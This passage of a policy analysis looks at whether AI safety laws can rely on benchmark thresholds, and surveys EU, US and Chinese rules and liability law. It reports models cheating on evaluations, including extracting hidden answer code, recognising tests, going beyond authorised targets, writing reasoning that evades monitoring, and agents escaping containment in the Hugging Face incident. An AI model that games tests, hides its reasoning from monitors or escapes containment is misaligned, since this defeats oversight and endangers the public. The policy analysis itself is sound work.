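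A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

Using new questions can reduce the problem of models remembering answers. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original version but 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the new questions may also be harder. But a regulator relying on the old version would have thought the two models much closer in ability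 than the new version suggests.

Developers usually want high scores on these tests, but a legal limit on dangerous abilities would make them want low ones. If a model had already seen the answers, its score would then overstate the danger, which at least errs on the side of caution. The bigger worry is that testers might not try hard to bring out a model's full abilities. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results show how easily that could happen, since a developer could truthfully report only the 17.5% score from the "low" reasoning setting.

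Models can also distort test results by cheating. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

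| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks. If a law required extra safeguards above 48 hours, Sol would need them under two of the three scoring methods.

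METR's usual method makes sense for measuring honest work, but it could mislead in a test for dangerous abilities. Breaking into the hidden parts of a test would make a model look less capable, even though this is one of the abilities that regulators worry about.

METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies on the kind of expert judgement that a numerical limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

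### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

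METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. METR said it might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

That makes one of OpenAI's best results hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when testers asked the models to evade monitoring.

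Astra's training may well have made it more obedient, but a score of 0% can't rule out that it recognised the test. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat that score alone as proof of good behaviour. Comparing it with records of the model's behaviour in real use would help, especially if developers had to keep those records.

A model's awareness that it is being tested seems less likely to spoil a trial that measures what people achieve with its help. But the model could still give those people worse help than usual, and the testers might mistake that for a lack of ability in the model.

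### A test that lasted 14 months

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, contains problems that can take a specialist days to solve. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

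The best score on the Tier 4 math problems was 31% by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September, Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it no longer distinguished between the best models.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to the FrontierMath test that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7.

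ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard. A committee that began writing Tier 4 into a standard in July 2025 would therefore have finished in mid-2028, almost two years after the test stopped being useful.

Even a rule written immediately would soon have become less useful. A law requiring extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on Tier 4 would have applied to no model in January 2026. By September, it would have applied to all five models for which OpenAI published a score, because the lowest score was 73.2%. Covering all five might still have been right, but a regulator could no longer have used the rule to decide which of them needed the most attention.

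Researchers can build harder tests. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a test of 68 selected problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored zero. The first scores on Tier 4 were similar, so this test may not stay difficult for as long as a law is in force.

Replacing the test also changes what a fixed limit means. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail a 50% limit on the original ExploitBench but easily pass it on the new version. Before switching, a regulator would need to run some models on both versions and adjust the limit.

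Human trials may stay informative for longer than written tests, because a model can keep getting more helpful after it answers every written question correctly. But trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Their results are therefore better evidence about mid-2025 models than about those on sale a year later.

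If the law fixed only the tolerable risk, a public body could retire a broken test within weeks, without waiting for a new law or international standard. The body would also need to keep the test questions secret. Epoch withholds some FrontierMath problems even from OpenAI, which funded the test, so it can check whether access gives OpenAI's models an advantage. On the Tier 4 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on those OpenAI hadn't seen and 25% on the rest, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

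### How much harm does a score represent?

Nobody has shown how long a model's time horizon must be before the model becomes dangerous. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and judged that the model represented a low-risk improvement. The estimate alone wasn't enough to support that judgement, and METR also considered whether OpenAI had changed the model's design, training incentives or access to tools in ways that mattered for risk.

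The 10-point limit on break-ins seems closer to measuring harm, but it doesn't account for how many people attempt them. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into company networks and 20% succeed. A model that raises the success rate to 30% causes 100 extra break-ins if the number of attempts stays the same. If the model also makes hacking so easy that 10,000 people try, the trial result is still 10 points, but break-ins rise by 2,800, from 200 to 3,000.

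Someone therefore has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. If a limit were based on a published estimate, even a rough one, critics could at least correct the estimate. There is no comparable way to estimate the number of victims from a percentage score on a mathematics test.

### What a law could already specify

Some useful requirements don't depend on measuring how dangerous a model is.

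A law on isolating test environments could forbid any connection between a hacking test and the internet, require separate systems for each group of AI agents, and make the developer hire people to attack the barriers before testing starts. An inspector could repeat those attacks. The obvious way to do better on the inspection is to build stronger barriers, so working to pass it is close to working on safety itself. The July 2026 incidents show that developers can misjudge those barriers, so the law should also require monitoring and a way to stop the test.

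**Security of model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A law could limit who can copy the weights, require records of every access and cap how much data can leave the computers that store them. Outside specialists could then test these measures by attempting a theft. Schuett and colleagues warned that a fixed list of measures might still miss attacks specific to AI.

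A law on incident reporting would have to define an incident, name who receives the report and set a deadline. For example, it could require a report within 72 hours whenever a model reaches a system outside its authorised test. Neither the developer nor the regulator would first have to decide how dangerous the model is. Inspectors could compare the reports with the developer's records, but only if the developer has to keep them.

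A law could require developers to give independent testers the access METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, a set-up guide for outside testers and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The law could also set a minimum number of weeks for testing.

A law could also protect the evaluator's freedom to publish by letting developers remove trade secrets but not findings that a model is dangerous. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR didn't change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

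These requirements would give regulators better evidence for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, but wouldn't settle the question. They could also make later tests more reliable.

### Developers rely on the same tests

Supporters of binding standards can fairly reply to much of this criticism that developers rely on imperfect tests too. OpenAI says that evaluation results inform its decisions about safety and release, so a flawed test can mislead the company as well as a regulator. Evidence that is too weak to justify a legal limit is also too weak to justify much confidence in a developer's decision to release a system.

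Developers can stop relying on a bad test as soon as they discover the problem, without waiting for a law to be amended. OpenAI, for example, dropped SWE-bench Verified. But a developer can also dismiss a sound test because it dislikes the result.

Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. A rather poor test flags 12 of them, along with 8 harmless ones. If developers can decide whether to act on the results, they dismiss 5 of the 12 correct warnings and 6 of the 8 false ones. Their staff also find 4 of the 8 dangerous models the test missed.

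| How the test is used | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides what to make of the result | 9 | 2 |
| A fail blocks release, but the developer still judges models that pass | 4 | 8 |
| The result decides every release | 8 | 8 |

Even this poor test prevents more than half of the dangerous releases when it is a minimum requirement on top of the developer's judgement. It prevents only one when it replaces that judgement, because nobody acts on the dangers that the staff would have found. The same test could therefore be good enough to block a release but far from good enough to approve one.

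The floor's benefit depends on how often developers explain away a correct warning. If they did so in only one of those 12 cases, the floor would prevent one dangerous release but cause six needless delays. That would be worthwhile only if the danger were serious enough to justify the delays.

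## What binding AI rules now require, and how much judgement they leave to developers

Legislators have mostly avoided writing required test results into AI law. The binding rules in Europe and the United States require frontier developers to manage risk and disclose how they do it, but let them make the first judgement about how much risk is acceptable. China's rules do set quotas and pass rates, but mostly for dangers other than weapons and hacking. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

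| Rule | Who decides what is safe enough? | Floor or replacement? | Who checks? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models (since August 2025) | The developer, but the European Commission can overrule it | Floor, mostly on process | The Commission | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly an order to withdraw the model |
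| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | The developer | Floor on process, which the developer largely writes | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 813 (from January 2027) | The developer | Neither, because it is voluntary | An approved auditor, if the developer hires one | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Much as in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million per violation |
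| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | The developer | Much as in California | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The developer | Neither, because it is voluntary | An outside auditor | Nothing in law |
| China's labelling standard (since September 2025) | The state, for labels only | Replacement of judgement about labels | The internet regulator | Penalties under existing internet laws |
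| China's security standard for generative AI (since November 2025) | The state sets the pass rates, but the provider writes the questions | The closest to a replacement | The provider or its assessor, then the internet regulator | The provider may be unable to register its service |

### Europe: the developer judges first

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model from theft. The article doesn't set a maximum test score or a tolerable level of risk.

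A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define levels of risk in advance, decide which levels are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

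For the break-in trial, a signatory might set its limit at a gain of 10 points. Reporting that the model's measured gain was 6 would not be enough. The signatory would also have to explain why its margin was large enough when the true gain could be 18. This requirement constrains careless reasoning, but it still lets the developer choose the limit.

The Code is more specific about reporting. A signatory has two days to make a first report of an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Schuett and colleagues recommended something close to this combination of precise duties to report and general duties to assess.

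Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Under the Act, however, only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and the Code isn't one. Recognised European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and none yet covers frontier models. A standard that did would do far more than the Code to settle what counts as safe enough, and any gap in it would matter more.

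Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on frontier developers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, appoint outside experts, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. But it doesn't approve models in advance. Under the Code, a signatory normally sends in its safety report by the time it puts the model on the market, so the Commission may not start reading the report until customers are using the model. By contrast, British offshore operators had to wait for the regulator to accept their safety cases.

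### Standards that arrived too late

The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but these duties depend on unfinished standards. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to have the standards ready by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and the first of the main drafts, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025.

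The EU responded by postponing the high-risk duties. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force in July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date is a delay of 16 months and the second a delay of a year. The EU did not postpone the duties on frontier models.

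Companies fairly complained that without a standard they would have to guess what the law's broad requirements meant in practice. But the law could have applied without a presumption of conformity, with companies explaining their own methods, as frontier developers now do. People rejected by a faulty hiring system will now wait longer for protection because two private bodies were late with the standards. The delay also gives companies with engineers on a standards committee a reason not to hurry.

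Pouget and Zuhdi describe committee members who were uneasy about making value judgements. Those judgements probably account for some of the delay, and a later deadline doesn't give the members any more authority to make them.

### California: developers must keep their own promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that the law's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes their approach to the thresholds they use, safeguards, outside assessments, security and the risks of using models internally.

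California's SB 53 lists the topics developers must address but lets them decide how to address them. An analysis for the California Legislature called this a "very light-touch approach". According to the Act's statement of purpose, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

Enforcing companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model with a gain above 5 points, another sets its limit at 20, and both release models with a gain of 6. The first can be fined up to $1 million, while the second has kept its promise.

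Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it dropped its pledge to pause. Even a pledge in the compliance framework would have had limited protection, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

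The duty to justify changes still stops a developer from quietly loosening a limit on the morning of a release, and it gives critics a text they can hold the developer to. Critics tried to do so within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and perhaps SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". A court settling such a dispute would have to decide what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept to it, but not whether the release was safe.

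SB 53 also covers only extreme harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that helped hackers break into hundreds of company networks one at a time might never reach either threshold.

The reporting duty is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and caused no known injuries. Although it could easily be the most informative AI accident of the year, it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report it.

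### Two floors that legislators removed

A California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

Governor Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended Act drops the original ban and follows California's law closely. According to Davis Polk, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks.

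Hochul had a point that "unreasonable risk" would have given a developer with a 6-point result very little guidance. But the final law doesn't specify how much risk is too much either. It replaces the vague limit with a precise requirement that each developer have a document supplying that detail itself.

New York may eventually require more of developers than California does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. An office with technical staff could use that power to specify what developers must report about their tests, and to update the rules without a new statute. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million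 per violation.

A fine of that size is unlikely to determine whether a developer releases a model. If a month's delay cost the developer £50 million in sales, breaking the rule would be more profitable even if a fine were certain. The threat of bad publicity or a court order may be a stronger deterrent.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026, in SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law of this kind. Unlike the other two, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that the audits are annual and start in 2028, that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and that penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

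Illinois will also require faster incident reporting. The Illinois Senate Democrats say developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must publish redacted versions of their audit reports.

Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. That is an improvement on taking a developer's word. OpenAI monitored its commercial products but not the research where its least tested models ran. An auditor might have noticed this gap if OpenAI's framework had committed it to monitoring that research. Otherwise, the auditor could have recorded full compliance, because the audit checks whether a developer follows the law, and the law mostly requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

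California is regulating AI auditors before it requires anyone to use them. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations". Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit.

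An earlier draft would have created a commission to publish two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for systems that substantially exceed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The second set would have made clear to developers that the first was only a minimum. The enacted law is less ambitious and leaves the agency to gather existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

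BSA, a software industry group, called even the voluntary version premature, because California had no general requirement for private companies to have AI audits. The objection has some merit, since nobody knows how many developers will volunteer. But if a later legislature made audits compulsory, already having qualified auditors would help.

Under SB 813 the developer can choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's factories used to. The fee must be at market rates and can't depend on the result. This bars the developer from paying more for a favourable audit, but an auditor may still be lenient to keep a client.

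A companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from conducting compliance audits from January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how legislators weakened the bill before it passed. One draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version forbids them to seek or accept one only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could start work for the developer within days of finishing.

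At federal level, the closest equivalent is the accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, some of which Illinois also requires. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that leaves loses only any goodwill it gained by signing.

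### China: quotas, pass rates and labels

Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with GB, from recommended ones, which begin with GB/T. The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, and providers have had to follow it since September 2025.

The standard specifies even the size of labels. The text on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels if that side is 1,080 pixels. A label on a video must stay up for at least two seconds. A provider can't use a smaller label even if it thinks one would work as well. This does little harm, because labels appear millions of times and it helps if they look alike. The standard replaces the provider's judgement on a small question, but it doesn't address the dangers of the model itself.

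The security standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, reaches further into the model. It took over from a 2024 technical document. Besides the refusal tests that Hadfield and Clark describe, the requirements include:

- a check by hand of at least 4,000 items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable;
- a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks;
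- a test of at least 1,000 of those questions, with at least 90% of the answers acceptable.

Formally, this standard is only recommended. It has force because China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of services to the public that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register. Officials use the standard to judge the assessment, so a provider that doesn't meet the standard is unlikely to be able to launch lawfully. Europe's presumption of conformity works similarly.

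Even here the provider keeps some judgement. It writes its own question bank, so a provider that wants to pass can write easy questions. The pass rate is also quite lenient, since a model can answer 15 of 300 sampled questions that it ought to refuse and still pass the refusal test. The same limit applies whether those answers are slightly rude jokes, for which it might be reasonable, or instructions for making nerve agents, where even one answer would be too many.

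Under the 2023 measures, a provider that meets the standard must still stop any unlawful content it finds, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The standard is therefore a legal minimum, though a provider that has met every quota may see little reason to look for further problems.

Most of the 31 risks concern content: discrimination, breaches of commercial law, violations of personal rights and material that the state considers subversive. The standard therefore offers limited guidance on whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network. It does show that a government can replace a company's judgement about acceptable output with its own. The democratic case for doing so is hard to make in China, where the people at risk can't vote out the officials who set the limits.

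### When obeying the rules isn't a defence

Whether any of these rules works as a minimum standard depends partly on whether a developer that complies can still be liable for harm. American negligence law normally treats safety laws as minimums. A company that breaks one is usually negligent for that reason alone, if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident, but a company can still be found negligent even if it complied. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats compliance as evidence of reasonable care, not proof.

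Courts take the same view of an industry's habits. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The main exception is doctors, whom courts have traditionally judged by what other doctors do. An AI developer would like to be judged by what other developers do, but it would have to explain why companies with so much to gain from a release deserve the same trust as doctors.

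AI developers can also be sued under laws much older than SB 53. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

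These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and that the order would cover monitoring and secure testing environments. If the suit succeeds, a court will have imposed something like a containment standard on one developer after the accident.

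The wording of a safety law can also affect whether a developer has a defence to a nuisance claim. Under California's Civil Code, nothing done under the express authority of a statute can be a nuisance. SB 53 doesn't authorise a developer to release or test anything, so OpenAI probably couldn't use it as a defence. A statute under which a model "may be released" once it scored below 10 points might provide one, even if legislators weren't thinking about liability.

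Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT uses ordinary law more broadly, with claims that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Strict liability would make the company pay for a defective product even if it had been careful. No court has yet settled how well these old categories fit AI models.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Meeting safety rules is generally no defence unless those rules required the defect. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage, the court presumes it was defective. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of a break-in, though an injured patient might be able to claim.

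### How a safe harbour turns a floor into a ceiling

Legislatures can reverse this rule by making compliance a complete defence, as American law does for some medical devices. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law barred his claims about the catheter's design and label, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both after a detailed review.

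A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the same court reached the opposite result for a drug. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea medicine whose label the FDA had also approved. The court let her keep her damages, reasoning that the manufacturer was responsible for its label at all times and could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency. It also noted that the FDA had limited resources and that the company knew more about its own drug.

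That reasoning applies strongly to frontier AI, where the developer may discover a danger soon after an evaluator leaves. A device-style rule would make more sense if the regulator had examined the model as thoroughly as the FDA examined Riegel's catheter, but none of the American AI laws provides for such an examination.

A hypothetical example shows the effect on a developer's choices. Suppose a model has passed the official test but would still cause £100 million of harm, and extra safeguards costing £30 million would cut that harm to £20 million. Suppose also that, under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay 60% of any harm that occurs.

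| What a pass means in court | Share of harm the developer pays | What the safeguards save it | Does it install them for £30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | £48 million | Yes |
| Some evidence of care | 30% | £24 million | No |
| Complete defence | 0% | Nothing | No |

The safeguards would cost £30 million and prevent £80 million of harm, so the developer ought to install them whatever legal weight the court gives the pass. But if the pass is a complete defence, the developer has no financial reason to do so, and the minimum standard becomes in effect a maximum. As in the delegation model, this can be worse than having no minimum standard.

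The middle row shows that a pass can stop the developer from doing more even when it isn't a complete defence. Here the developer stops once its expected share falls below 37.5%. A law that merely lets juries hear about a successful audit could have that effect if juries find audits very persuasive.

SB 813 has moved between these rows. Its original version appears to have tied certification to protection from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, much as Ball proposed. The enacted text says that an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. Meeting the standard is therefore a legal minimum rather than a complete defence, though how this works in practice will depend on juries. Under the statute, failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself create liability either.

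A safe harbour that lapses when a developer ignores a known flaw can also discourage developers from looking for flaws. A legislature that wants to reward compliance could avoid this by making protection depend on continued testing after release, or by reducing the damages compliant developers owe instead of eliminating them.

A fair counterargument is that a developer facing unpredictable juries might withhold useful models. This argument is stronger for harms the regulator examined than for dangers nobody considered.

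### Little evidence of effects so far

No published study shows that any of these laws has made frontier models safer. The Commission has had its powers for four months. New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect, and Illinois's first audits are more than a year away. China has the longest experience. Its internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025, which shows that companies can meet the requirements but not whether their models are safer as a result.

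SB 53 provides the most evidence. It didn't prevent OpenAI's containment failure in July, seven months after it took effect, or stop two leading developers from rewriting their policies. But disclosure has increased, and watchdogs have used it. The law doesn't account for all of the increase, because several companies published policies before any statute required them to, and Europe was asking for similar documents.

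The dispute between California and OpenAI raises doubts about how much outsiders can learn from these laws. The California Attorney General claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and heavily edited messages. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports. If the state is even partly right, the chief enforcer of a law built on transparency still lacks a clear view of the best-known AI accident so far.

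Better evidence will be hard to get. Kahn and colleagues could estimate the effect of New York's sepsis rules because hospitals in four other states weren't subject to them. A frontier developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a rule in Illinois also affects customers in Ohio, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, but there are only a handful of such developers. Researchers may learn more from the Illinois audit reports, particularly if different auditors examine the same developer and disagree.
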